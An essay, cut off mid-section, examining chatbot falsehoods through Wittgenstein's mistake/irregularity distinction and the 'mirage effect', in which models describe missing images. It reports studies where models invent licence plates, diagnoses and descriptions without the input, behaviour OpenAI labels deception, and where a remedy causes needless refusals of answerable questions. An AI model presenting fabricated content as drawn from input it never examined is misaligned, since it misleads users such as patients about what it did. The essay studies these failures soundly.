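2. It can fit in only if the speaker already judges most things as other people do (§156).
3. Some false statements contradict so much of what everyone takes for granted that they no longer fit in (§§70–71, 75).
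4. These statements are not mistakes, although they are false (§§72, 155).
5. The step from mistakes to these statements is not a step to ever more improbable mistakes, because the idea of a mistake stops applying (§54).

The first premise is the easiest to attack. Wittgenstein puts it as a question and qualifies it with "roughly", and an opponent can reply that "mistake" means any false statement made sincerely. Wittgenstein himself wavers in §659. He writes that a man who says he has just had lunch may be lying or out of his wits but can't be mistaken, then concedes that the man could be mistaken if he fell asleep after the meal and woke an hour later without realising he had slept. Wittgenstein keeps the distinction but now describes it as one between different kinds of mistake.

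The difference does not depend on what we call it. Suppose a woman who moved from Sydney to London last week writes her Sydney address on a form. She is out by about 17,000 kilometres, but everyone understands what happened, and a reminder is enough to correct her. Now suppose a man who has lived at number 12 for ten years says seriously that he has always lived at number 14. He is out by only a few metres, but his family would want him to see a doctor. The two may be equally confident, and each error may lead to just one lost parcel, so distance from the truth, confidence and harm do not explain the difference.

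Both addresses are factual errors, since both people present something false as true. Wittgenstein uses "mistake" more narrowly, dividing false statements into those that are mistakes and those that are not. The two groups differ in kind if no change along the four scales of error would turn one into the other.

### Irregular output from chatbots

In §67 Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps going wrong about things other people can't get wrong. He gives a false address, age and home town, with every sign of certainty. Chatbots do something similar, and Ariso and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, use Wittgenstein's distinction between errors and irregularities to sort chatbot output. They observe that none of the hundreds of published definitions and classifications of "AI hallucination" considers this distinction. They illustrate it with chatbot outputs from earlier publications,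 then use it to judge the replacements others have proposed for the word "hallucination". They argue that a good replacement should cover both errors and irregularities, but they don't claim to settle which word that is.

On their account, users can understand an error but find an irregularity entirely incomprehensible. This is because an irregularity violates the certainties that meaningful language depends on, and so leaves a "grammatical gap".

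The number of false claims in a statement does not determine whether it is an error or an irregularity. The account of the invented Second Treaty of Ghent contains perhaps a dozen false claims, yet it looks like an error on Ariso and Bannister's terms, because countries do sign treaties about rivers and historians do write monographs about them. The statement that cabbages eat goats makes only one false claim, but it is a much better candidate for an irregularity.

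Ariso and Bannister conclude that the most trustworthy AI systems may be those that recognise the limits of their knowledge, rather than those whose output seems perfect. This advice suits errors better than irregularities. A chatbot can flag a date as uncertain, but when it describes cabbages eating goats, the problem is not a missing fact about cabbages.

### Weirdness in newer models

The cabbages come from Schneier and Sanders's essay on the weirdness of AI mistakes. The essay doesn't mention Wittgenstein, but its ending comes close to his distinction. Schneier and Sanders write that people sometimes make random and incomprehensible mistakes, but rarely, and that such mistakes often point to a more serious problem. They also say that anyone using a model on a business problem needs to be sure it won't forget what money is. Forgetting a price is a mistake, whereas forgetting what money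 is would undermine everything else in the plan.

They propose two remedies. A developer could train models to make more human-like mistakes by penalising a mistake more heavily the less intelligible it is. A user could ask a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This repetition would annoy a person but isn't a problem with a model.

The first remedy would also test whether weirdness differs in kind from factual error. Suppose a model gave 100 false answers in 1,000, 20 of them bizarre, and after the remedy it still gave 100 false answers, but only 2 were bizarre. Weirdness would have fallen by 90% while factual error stayed the same. It is less clear whether this would help anyone, because users notice when a chatbot tells them to put glue on pizza but might not notice a slightly wrong oven temperature.

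Schneier and Sanders wrote in January 2025, and models have become much more capable since. Their essay gives examples but no figures, so it provides no baseline for judging whether models in late 2026 still err in this way. A fair comparison would put the same questions to old and new models, collect their false answers, and have judges rate each answer for strangeness without knowing which model produced it. The judges would also need to rate an equal number of false answers from each model, or the newer one would look less strange just because it was wrong less often.

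Two pieces of indirect evidence suggest that the most visible weirdness in models' output fades before the false statements do. An interview in Scientific American contrasts the half-garbled text of early neural networks, which were small enough to run on a laptop, with the coherent answers people now get when they ask whether something is poisonous to dogs. Toxicologists have warned that some of those answers are dangerous. However, an irregular sentence need not be garbled, since "Cabbages eat goats" is grammatical.

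The other evidence comes from *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (2026), which studies cases where something went wrong but the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Its examples include confident wrong answers, professional-looking work that misses what the user wanted, and conversations that end smoothly with the user misinformed. None of these is weird, so the study shows that weirdness is a poor guide to which failures matter. It can't show that bizarre failures are rare, because it selects for failures that pass without comment, which would leave out many bizarre ones. It also describes older models, since its data come from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations released in 2024.

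### Certainties change

Wittgenstein himself raises the first objection to drawing a line between mistakes and irregularities. In §§96–99 he compares a community's certainties to the bed of a river and its ordinary beliefs to the water. The bed guides the water, but it also shifts, and the two are not sharply divided. Part of the bank is hard rock and part is sand that washes away. In §673 he adds that it is not always clear whether someone can't be mistaken or can hardly be mistaken.

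One of Wittgenstein's own examples soon stopped being certain. He treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, and wrote in §108 of *On Certainty* that the whole of physics forbids believing otherwise. The book was published in 1969, the year of the first moon landing. A man who said in 1950 that his neighbour had just come back from the moon would have seemed out of his mind, but in August 1969 he would have seemed merely mistaken.

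The lack of a sharp border does no more harm here than it does to the concept of a heap. A bigger problem is that frequency can move the border. Wittgenstein's irregularity happens "as an exception", and he grants in §646 that if people regularly found they had not been competent to judge, the language-game would change completely. The first lawyer to get an invented court case from a chatbot may not have known that software could invent one. Lawyers now know to check, so the legal profession has prepared a place for such output, though the output may be exactly the same as before. A change in rate, one of the four scales, can therefore turn an irregularity into an ordinary mistake.

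The best reply is that people can learn to expect only some irregularities. They can learn to expect invented cases because looking up a case is normal and the rest of the chatbot's answer can still be useful. But if half of a chatbot's answers were like the one about cabbages, users would stop asking it questions rather than learn to check what it says about cabbages. This reply keeps the distinction for extreme irregularities but gives it up for milder ones, which are probably more common.

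### Bizarre output with a dull cause

A strange answer can have an ordinary technical explanation. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which would be alarming from an adult who can read. But the model receives tokens, not letters, and a token may contain several letters. In *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'*, Marwala (2025) takes this view of false output in general. He calls it a computational artifact, an error that engineers should reduce with better data and algorithms, and he objects to describing it in psychiatric language.

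On Wittgenstein's account, a mistake has a ground as well as a cause, so finding the cause of a failure doesn't show whether it had a ground. Mental disturbances have ordinary causes too, such as a fever or a blow to the head, but nobody concludes that a delirious patient has made a mistake.

Some explanations, though, name a cause and also show how an error fits in with what the model gets right. Once a user knows about tokens, the answer about DEEPSEEK looks like that of someone who has to count the letters in a word he has heard but never seen written down, so by the standard of §74 it was a mistake after all. If a hardware fault had scrambled a few of the model's weights and produced the cabbages, it would explain the output completely without making it fit in with anything the model gets right.

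It is debatable whether a language model can have a ground for anything. Hacker's translation generally uses "reason" where the older one has "ground", to keep the connection with reasoning, and that makes the requirement sound even harder for a program to meet. But §74 roughly explains having a ground as fitting in with what the speaker gets right, and researchers could check for that without deciding whether models reason. For each false answer, they could ask the model a dozen related questions, each in a new conversation so that the false answer could not influence the replies. A model that dates the Treaty of Ghent to 1815 would probably also say that it ended the War of 1812 and that the United States ratified it in 1815, and the false date fits in well with both. A model that gave the false answer about cabbages might also say that cabbages are plants, that plants have no mouths and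 that goats eat cabbages, and the false answer would fit in with none of these. Asking the model to explain itself would be less useful, since Schneier and Sanders warn that models can produce plausible explanations for ridiculous answers.

### Incomprehensible to whom?

Ariso and Bannister define irregularities partly by their effect on users, and users differ. Suppose a chatbot describes a chess game in which White's bishop moves from c1 to c4. Someone who has never played chess won't notice anything wrong, but a player will, because bishops move diagonally and those squares are on the same file. Yet a correct explanation of quantum mechanics baffles most people. If bafflement were the test, the correct explanation would count as an irregularity and the illegal bishop move would not.

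They can reply that the standard is the practice, not any particular reader. Whether an English sentence is grammatical depends on how English speakers talk, and a reader who doesn't know English can't make a sentence ungrammatical by failing to follow it. In the same way, the bishop's move has no place in chess, whoever is reading. Wittgenstein's own test in §231 concerns evidence. If someone doubted that the earth existed a hundred years ago, Wittgenstein would not know what that person would still count as evidence. The test is about how a claim connects with ways of checking it, which several people can discuss and agree on.

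The reply works, but it requires dropping the word "incomprehensible", at least in the strong sense that Ariso and Bannister use. Readers understand "Cabbages eat goats" well enough to see that it is false and to laugh at it. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard give an example from Wittgenstein's early work of a sentence that makes no sense: "2+2 at 3 o'clock equals 4". Very little fluent chatbot output is like that. Users can't understand how anyone who knew what cabbages were could have come to say that they eat goats. This is closer to §54, where the mistake becomes inconceivable but the sentence remains clear.

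### Can a model violate a certainty it does not hold?

Wittgenstein locates certainty in what people do. Nobody checks that he still has two feet before getting up from a chair (§148), and "our acting" lies at the bottom of the language-game (§204). *Delusion Formation through Uncertainty and Possibility-blindness* (Ariso, 2019) likewise treats certainty as an attitude that shows in whatever people say and do, not as an idea or a state of mind. A chatbot has no body to act with in this way, and if it holds nothing certain, it seems to have no certainty to violate.

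How much this matters depends partly on whether hinge certainties are propositions, which Wittgenstein's readers dispute. Moyal-Sharrock thinks they are not, and Pritchard disagrees with her in their joint book. If certainty is purely a way of acting, it is doubtful that a program that only produces text can have it. If certainties can be propositions, a model that assigns "the earth is more than a hundred years old" a probability near 1 in every context might have something similar, though assigning a high probability to a claim is not the same as never questioning it.

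Taken strictly, the objection implies that a chatbot's wrong date for a battle isn't even a mistake, which few people would accept. Wittgenstein holds in §156 that a person must already judge as other people do to make a mistake. If language models don't judge, they can't make mistakes, and the distinction between mistakes and irregularities doesn't apply to them at all.

Ariso and Bannister can avoid the problem by saying that the certainties belong to the people who read the output. Suppose a railway's timetable software prints a train that leaves York at 9:40 and reaches London at 9:05 the same morning. The entry conflicts with the passengers' convictions about time, though the software has none. In an earlier paper, *Desorientación, locura y huecos gramaticales*, Ariso (2006) distinguishes madness from the grammatical gap that opens when a reaction has no place in the game being played.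 On that view, an output can leave such a gap without anything being deranged, so nobody needs to diagnose the software.

This seems to be the best version of the argument, but it supports only limited conclusions. If an irregularity is a conflict between an output and what readers take for granted, then finding one reveals nothing about the model's internal workings, and it doesn't show that irregular and ordinary false answers come from separate processes or need separate remedies. Only experiments on models can show that. The argument also gives a reason to look for a less comic sort of irregularity, in which an answer wrongly takes something for granted about the conversation itself, such as that the user has supplied an image.

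### Delusions that are true

Psychiatrists no longer treat falsehood as part of the definition of a delusion. The 2000 revision of the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which Ariso quotes, defined a delusion as a false belief that a person firmly holds despite obvious proof to the contrary. Critics objected to nearly every part of this definition, including the word "false". The fifth edition, published in 2013, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that are "not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

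Delusional jealousy shows why falsehood had to be dropped from the definition of delusion. Suppose a man becomes convinced that his wife is having an affair because the streetlights outside came on four minutes early, and no argument changes his mind. She is in fact having an affair, with a colleague he has never heard of. His belief is true, but he is still deluded. If she ended the affair, his belief would become false and his condition would not change.

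Delusion can occur without any falsehood, so by the first of the six tests for a difference in kind, it is not an extreme form of false belief. That doesn't make the jealous husband a case of Wittgenstein's irregularity, since affairs are common and his accusation is easy to understand. Ariso, following the philosopher Robert Klee, separates "pedestrian" delusions, which could be true, from "stark" ones, which could not. One patient believed that a man loved her and would soon declare it, although many people were trying to keep the two apart. This could have been true. Another repeatedly told hospital staff that she had died two weeks earlier, and asked whether she was already in heaven. Only the second patient's belief contradicts something that everyone takes for granted.

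The husband's belief has more in common with an ungrounded answer. It is true but doesn't depend on any evidence, much like a chatbot's correct answer that cites a document the chatbot never used. Unlike a delusion, which is fixed, a chatbot's correct answer may be dropped as soon as a user objects.

The philosopher Lucy Osler argues that users and chatbots can also sustain delusions together. The husband might ask a chatbot what the streetlights mean, get a sympathetic reply that treats the affair as established, and return the next day with more observations. Checking each reply separately for false statements might reveal very little, especially in his case, because the affair is real.

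## Models that describe images they were never given

A chatbot can respond as if it had received an image when it hasn't. Most leading models accept images as well as text, and an image can easily go missing, for example when an upload fails or the user forgets to attach the file. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro replied that it was a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it replied that there were ninety-eight people.

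They use the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model describes visual input that doesn't exist, without expressing uncertainty or saying that it is making an assumption. They contrast it with hallucination, which they define as filling in ungrounded details "within a valid epistemic frame". An epistemic frame is what an answer assumes about its situation. If a model invents a citation for an essay, the frame is still valid, because the user did ask for an essay and essays do have citations. But when a model describes an X-ray it was never given, the frame is false, because the whole answer assumes that there is an X-ray. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* calls the two failures fundamentally different.

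Part of this contrast comes from how hallucination is defined. Liu and colleagues define it as a claim that is false relative to a stated reference. That reference could be the list of things the user has supplied, so describing an X-ray the user never supplied would be a hallucination like any other. Asadi and colleagues also argue that a mirage answer can be entirely correct, which doesn't depend on the definition. Whether that is true depends on what the models do when the image is missing.

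### How often it happens

Asadi and colleagues built Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories including brain scans, birds, circuit diagrams and newspapers. Every question asks about an image that the model is not given. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and a response that did neither counted as a mirage. The models they tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding an instruction common in evaluations, to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them.

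The invented content varied between models. When asked about a microscope slide that was never provided, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. Three models identified the same missing astronomical photograph as Mars, Saturn and the Moon respectively. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of missing medical image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named diseases more often, many of them urgent, such as heart attacks and melanoma.

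The prompt for the diagnoses began "number of image attachments: 1", imitating the note that software attaches to a real image. In that experiment, the researchers introduced the false premise that there was an image, and the model answered as if it were true. The main Phantom-0 run had no such note, though a question like "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" already implies that there is an X-ray and a fracture. The models produced mirages less often in the companies' own chat apps than when accessed directly, until the researchers added the line about attachments.

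The rate also depends on training. OpenAI had reported a test for the same failure in its August 2025 system card (a safety report) for GPT-5. It removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and classed 87% of responses from its older model o3 as deceptive, against 9% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained the newer model on requests with missing content and rewarded it for admitting the problem. The questions, prompts and grading all differed from those of Phantom-0, so the 9% doesn't contradict the figure of 60%.

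OpenAI classifies this behaviour as deception because the reply misrepresents what the model did. Anthropic classifies it as "input hallucinations", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The same output is therefore called a mirage, a deception or a hallucination, depending on who publishes the figures.

Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested newer models slightly differently. They paired each question in turn with the right image, a wrong image of the same type, a wrong image from another field, and a black rectangle. They reported mirages as a share of all these inputs, so the highest possible score was 75%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 57.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 72.6%, so they answered confidently on about 76% and 97% of the inputs that could not support an answer. These figures are probably too high, because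 the judge checked only for uncertainty and would also have counted a correct description of the wrong image as a mirage.

Miah and colleagues then asked the models to answer and also to classify each image as related, unrelated or blank. The rates fell to 11.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 17.7% for GPT-5.4, though the weakest model's rate stayed at 75%. So the stronger models can usually tell that an image doesn't fit the question, but with an ordinary prompt they answer anyway.

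### Right answers without the image

Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

Lucky guesses account for some of the accuracy that models keep without images. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions about microscope images, each with five options, so random guessing would get about 208 right, or 20%. GPT-5.1 got 456 right without images, or 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with them. It kept 71% of its accuracy, but random guessing alone would have kept 33%. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies to account for chance lowers the 71% to 57%. GPT-5.1 would also be expected to get about 456 right if it worked out 310 answers from the text and guessed the other 732 at random. Chance matters even more on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology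 questions, because the version tested has only yes-or-no questions and random guessing would get about half of them right.

That still leaves some 310 answers that chance can't explain. To see how well a model could do with such text cues alone, Asadi and colleagues trained what they call a super-guesser, a small model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from the benchmark ReXVQA, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every leading image model and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

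This doesn't make the model better at radiology than the radiologists, because it had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and could learn how their writers phrase a right answer. The result does show that a high score on ReXVQA, even with a convincing explanation, is no evidence that the test-taker examined an X-ray.

To get a fairer comparison, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects. The filter removed about three quarters of the questions overall and changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks.

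Chance inflates these numbers too. If three models guess independently among five options, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that at least one is right. The procedure would therefore throw out about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. It also selects for questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. So Asadi and colleagues treat the cleaned scores as a way to compare those three models, not as a measure of how well any of them interprets images.

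Models that answer questions about images without using them are an old problem. Miah and colleagues cite studies from 2017 and 2018 in which models relied on patterns in language instead. MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 829 of its 1,730 questions correctly without images. OpenAI published its missing-image test seven months before *Mirage*. Asadi and colleagues added a large set of fluent descriptions that a reader can't tell from descriptions of images the model was given, a comparison with open guessing, and the claim that the failure is different from hallucination.

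### An argument from correct answers

Asadi and colleagues do not set out their reasoning in steps, but it can support an argument that the mirage effect differs in kind from factual error:

1. A model can answer a question about an image it never received, and every statement in its answer can be true.
2. The answer is a failure all the same.
3. An answer in which every statement is true contains no factual error.
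4. More factual error cannot consist of no factual error.
5. So the failure is not an amount of factual error.

Step 3 follows from the definition of factual error, and step 4 is hard to deny. An answer with no errors cannot raise the error rate, depart from the truth or express confidence in a falsehood. Only the first two premises still need to be examined.

A 1948 example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell supports the second. A man looks at a clock that shows 3:20, not realizing it has stopped, and concludes that it is 3:20. He happens to be right, but he doesn't know the time, and he would have believed the same thing at four o'clock. Similarly, suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether her X-ray shows a broken collarbone. The upload fails, but the chatbot still says the collarbone is broken. It is, but the chatbot would have given the same answer if the bone had been healthy.

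A model without its image is still right much more often than chance, because the question contains so many clues to the answer. But that doesn't fix the defect. A radiologist who reported "no collapsed lung" on every scan without opening the files would usually be right, and the hospital would still dismiss her when it found out. People send scans to a radiologist to find out which patients are not typical, and her reports would not help them do that.

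### Is it a false statement about the input?

Russell's example also shows a weakness in the first premise, because the man falsely believes that the clock is running. Likewise, "The image shows a fracture" is false if there is no image, and Gemini's invented transcriptions opened with phrases such as "Based on the image provided". On this view, a mirage is an ordinary factual error about the input, and the rest of the answer follows from that error.

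The definition of the mirage effect strengthens this objection. A model that answers a multiple-choice question with the letter B makes no claim about an image, so its answer can be free of falsehood, but the answer doesn't meet the definition of a mirage because it doesn't describe anything. (The benchmark prompts told the models they had to choose an option.) An answer that does describe the missing image is a mirage, but it seems to contain a false statement. The first premise requires an answer that is a mirage and contains no false statement.

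Suppose a patient's X-ray fails to upload, but the chatbot tells her, "Your X-ray shows a broken left collarbone," and the X-ray on her computer does show one. A fact-checker with the X-ray would find nothing to correct. The only falsehood is the implied claim that the chatbot has examined the X-ray. Someone could count that as a factual error, but they would then have to count every true answer that cites a document the model didn't use. They would be broadening "factual error" to include failures of grounding, and conceding that checking the stated facts is not enough to find them.

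A model can also receive an image and not use it. Its answer then correctly presupposes an image, and the description can be accurate in every detail. The only fault is that the model would have given the same answer for a different image.

The argument succeeds, but it shows only that missing grounding differs from factual error. Missing grounding doesn't require a false frame, and when the frame is false, the answer usually says something untrue about the input. Anyone who defends the mirage effect as a separate kind of failure needs evidence that these false statements behave differently from others, for instance that they don't become rarer when a model's other answers improve.

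### Telling the model to guess

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues stopped implying that GPT-5.1 had been given an image and changed little else. They again gave it the questions from three benchmarks without images, but told it that the image had been removed and instructed it to take its best guess and give a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subject categories, better in five and equally well in two.

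Removing the false frame made wrong answers more common. If the frame were just a lot of factual error, removing it should have made them rarer. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model has at least two modes of operation. In one, it cautiously picks the most likely option from the text. In the other, it proceeds as if an image were there, which somehow draws on further patterns in the questions.

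The instruction may have lowered the accuracy. It asked for a guess and a written reason, and it followed a prompt that told the model to answer from the image, so GPT-5.1 received conflicting instructions. Wording alone can change these scores. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues tested only one wording of the instruction on one model. A better test would use several wordings, including one that tells the model the image is missing and asks for the most accurate answer possible, without mentioning guesses. Until someone tries that, the drop in accuracy is weak evidence for two modes.

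### Training a model to decline

More direct evidence comes from Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, who trained models to decline when the image doesn't fit the question. They trace mirages to the way developers train models on images. During training, a model gets an image V and a question Q and has to give a high probability to the correct answer A. A model that ignores images can still do well if the questions give the answers away. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the best possible model of that sort does worse than the best model overall by exactly

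I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer. The difference is the information that the image adds for someone who already has the question. Suppose the wording makes "no" 90% likely and the image always settles the matter. Ignoring the image then costs 0.47 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if the wording left the answer at fifty-fifty. If the wording makes "no" 99% likely, the cost is only 0.08 bits. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so nothing in training penalises a model for describing one.

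Their remedy puts such questions into the training data. They first train part of the model to match questions to the right images. Then they present each question four times: with the right image, a black one, a wrong image of the same type and a wrong image from another field. The model has to answer the first and decline the other three. They applied this to ten open models, some more than once, for a total of 15 training runs. On 1,000 new questions, mirage rates on the unsuitable images were between 0.450 and 0.882 before training and between 0.029 and 0.181 after.

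For the question of kind, the most useful results are those from the versions of the remedy that failed. Ahmed and colleagues retrained one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on different selections of examples:

| Training examples | Mirage rate on unsuitable images | Accuracy with the right image | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 49.0% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 96.4% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
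| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 77.3% | 56.8% | 0.4% |
| Right, black and wrong images | 6.1% | 51.8% | 22.2% |

Training only on correct images raised the model's accuracy by about seven points but more than doubled its mirage rate. This is close to the test in which a remedy for factual error leaves another failure in place, but here the other failure got much worse. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about a real image didn't help much either. The rate fell only with training examples where the problem was the image itself.

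Each question appeared with its right image and with unsuitable ones, such as a black rectangle. The model could therefore get better at answering a question about a chest X-ray and also become more likely to answer it when no chest X-ray was shown. Its description of a black rectangle is false too, but the model did not get better on one topic and worse on another, because the topics were the same. Knowing more about chests does not prevent this failure. The result comes from a single small model, and some of the gain in accuracy may reflect practice with the expected style of answer, so it needs repeating on larger models.

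Most of the mirages that remained after the full remedy occurred when the model received a wrong image of the right type, such as a different patient's scan. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell from 0.739 to 0.004 on black images and from 0.237 to 0.035 on images from another field, but only from 0.375 to 0.244 on images of the right type. These mirages are also the most like ordinary misreading, because the model has received the type of image it expected and only the content is wrong.

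The remedy also causes needless refusals. Across those four runs, the model refused 14.8% of questions that had the right image, up from 2.6%, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 0.029, but it refused 44.3% of questions that had the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The mirage rates are probably overestimates both before and after training, because people who labelled 420 of the responses agreed with only about 60% of the automatic judge's mirage verdicts.

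Ahmed and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family had fewer mirages to begin with (0.450 at 7 billion parameters, 0.386 at 32 billion and 0.281 at 72 billion). Asadi and colleagues compared successive versions of commercial models and found that newer ones sometimes had more. It is therefore unclear whether mirages become rarer as models improve, and OpenAI's drop from 87% to 9% came with training aimed at the problem.

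A common check for invented facts is also poor at detecting mirages. It involves asking a model the same question several times and looking for disagreement, on the theory that a model repeats what it has learned and varies what it makes up. Miah and colleagues measured how well different checks separate suitable images from unsuitable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the meanings of repeated answers scored 0.606. Measuring how well the image matches the question, without considering the answer, scored 0.880, though this method also had an easy filter for black images. It can't catch factual errors, since a model can still give a wrong answer about a well-matched image.

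### Looking inside with probes

None of this shows what happens inside a model when it describes a missing image. Researchers investigate such questions with probes. As a model processes text and images, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" or "no" depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers find the weights from labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If half of the new examples are "yes", guessing is right 50% of the time, so a much higher accuracy means that the activations carry information about the label, though the model may not use this information to produce its answer.

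Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used probes to look for mirages in answers that models gave when the image was present. Such an answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they ran each question with and without its image and compared the responses. If both gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image "mirage-like". If the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response with the image "non-mirage-like". They left out cases where both runs gave answers that differed in content or wording.

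This labelling can count an answer as mirage-like even when the model used the image. If a question strongly suggests pneumonia, the X-ray shows pneumonia, and the model reads the X-ray properly, its answer will be the same with and without the image. The label may therefore partly measure how easily the answer can be guessed from the question. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a heuristic.

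They tried to keep the probes from relying on superficial differences by rewording each question four times. When some wordings produced a mirage-like response and others did not, they trained the probes on a pair with one of each, so that the image and the meaning of the question were the same in both. They also trained a simple classifier on the words of the responses, to see how accurate it could be from the words alone. The table gives accuracies for two open models on three benchmarks, with the probes applied to each model's main stream of activations.

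| Accuracy (%) | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B: linear probe | 75.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 |
| Ovis2.5-2B: words only | 61.9 | 57.7 | 66.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B: difference probe | 97.4 | 90.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL: linear probe | 72.0 | 57.8 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL: words only | 59.1 | 54.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL: difference probe | 96.0 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

The linear probes beat the classifier that used only words, though sometimes barely, as on MedXpertQA with the smaller model. They are better evidence than the difference probe, even though its results look much stronger. The difference probe subtracts the activations without the image from those with it. The label depends on whether those two runs produced similar text, and similar text usually produces similar activations, so the difference probe may be detecting the similarity that the researchers used to make the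 label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues noticed that the probes did best on VQA-RAD. To explain this, they suggest that the mirage effect has two mechanisms. With textual bias, the model works out the answer from the question alone. With a spurious image, it builds something like a false picture in its activations and answers from that. They think that VQA-RAD produces mostly spurious images and that the other two benchmarks produce a mixture, which would be harder to detect with a single probe.

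To support this, they asked another model which questions a person could answer without the image. It judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirages needed the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much a question's wording raised the smaller model's probability for the correct answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". The wording raised that probability considerably on MMMU-Pro but lowered it slightly on average on VQA-RAD, so text cues alone don't seem to explain the mirages there. They then trained separate probes on questions that need the image and questions that don't. The probes did no better, which goes against the account, because separating the two mechanisms should have made each one easier to detect. They explain this result by saying that people and models need images for different questions.

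Ben-Levi and colleagues did no causal tests, such as altering the activations their probes had identified to see whether the mirages stopped or changed, and they present the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. If it is right, "mirage effect" covers two failures that look alike in the model's output. Textual bias would be close to ordinary guessing, and only the spurious image would fit the idea of a model proceeding as if it had an image.

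### The same failure in text

A text-only model can also present what it learned in training as if it came from evidence it was given. In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) treats all hallucination as this kind of failure. On her account, a model can legitimately answer either from the evidence supplied or from patterns it learned earlier. It hallucinates when it presents an answer based on learned patterns as though it were based on the evidence, whether or not the answer is true.

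Her largest test doesn't quite measure that, however. She gave three older OpenAI models 100 general-knowledge questions, left the space for a source text empty, and counted any answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. Without instructions to abstain, all three models answered every question. But answering a general question from memory is normal, and an answer that doesn't mention a source doesn't imply that there was one. The frame is false only if the model answers as if the empty space contained a document.

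A smaller part of the study comes closer. Hintsanen gave the models passages on the right subject that lacked the answer, and GPT-4o-mini still answered three of ten questions. The model had received a text and its reply went beyond it, which is more like being given the wrong scan of the right type than being given no scan. The result is only suggestive, because each condition had just ten questions and the study didn't check whether the replies attributed their content to the passage.

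The nearest match to Phantom-0 would be a request such as "What does the attached report give as last year's sales?" with no report attached. Anthropic's tests include 500 prompts with missing attachments or other missing content, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. A model that replies that the report gives sales of 4.2 million has falsely assumed that it was given the content, as has a model that reads a licence plate from a missing photograph, so the error doesn't depend on vision. The reply could even be true if the company's accounts were in the model's training data.

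## False answers from ignorance and false answers despite knowledge

Suppose someone asks two chatbots where negotiators signed the treaty that ended the War of 1812, and both answer "Paris". The first never learned that it was Ghent. The second did, and answers correctly when someone rewords the question. The answers are equally wrong, but Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, call such cases fundamentally different problems. A model that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, while a model that has the fact may only need a different prompt.

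In this research, a model "knows" a fact if it can produce that fact under certain conditions. This definition doesn't require settling whether the model believes anything. But the conditions vary a great deal between studies, and so do the results.

### How researchers decide that a model knows a fact

The simplest way to test whether a model knows an answer is to ask several times. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues put each trivia question to three small open models six times, once choosing the most likely token at every step and five times with some randomness. They counted six right answers as knowledge and six wrong ones as ignorance, and set aside everything in between.

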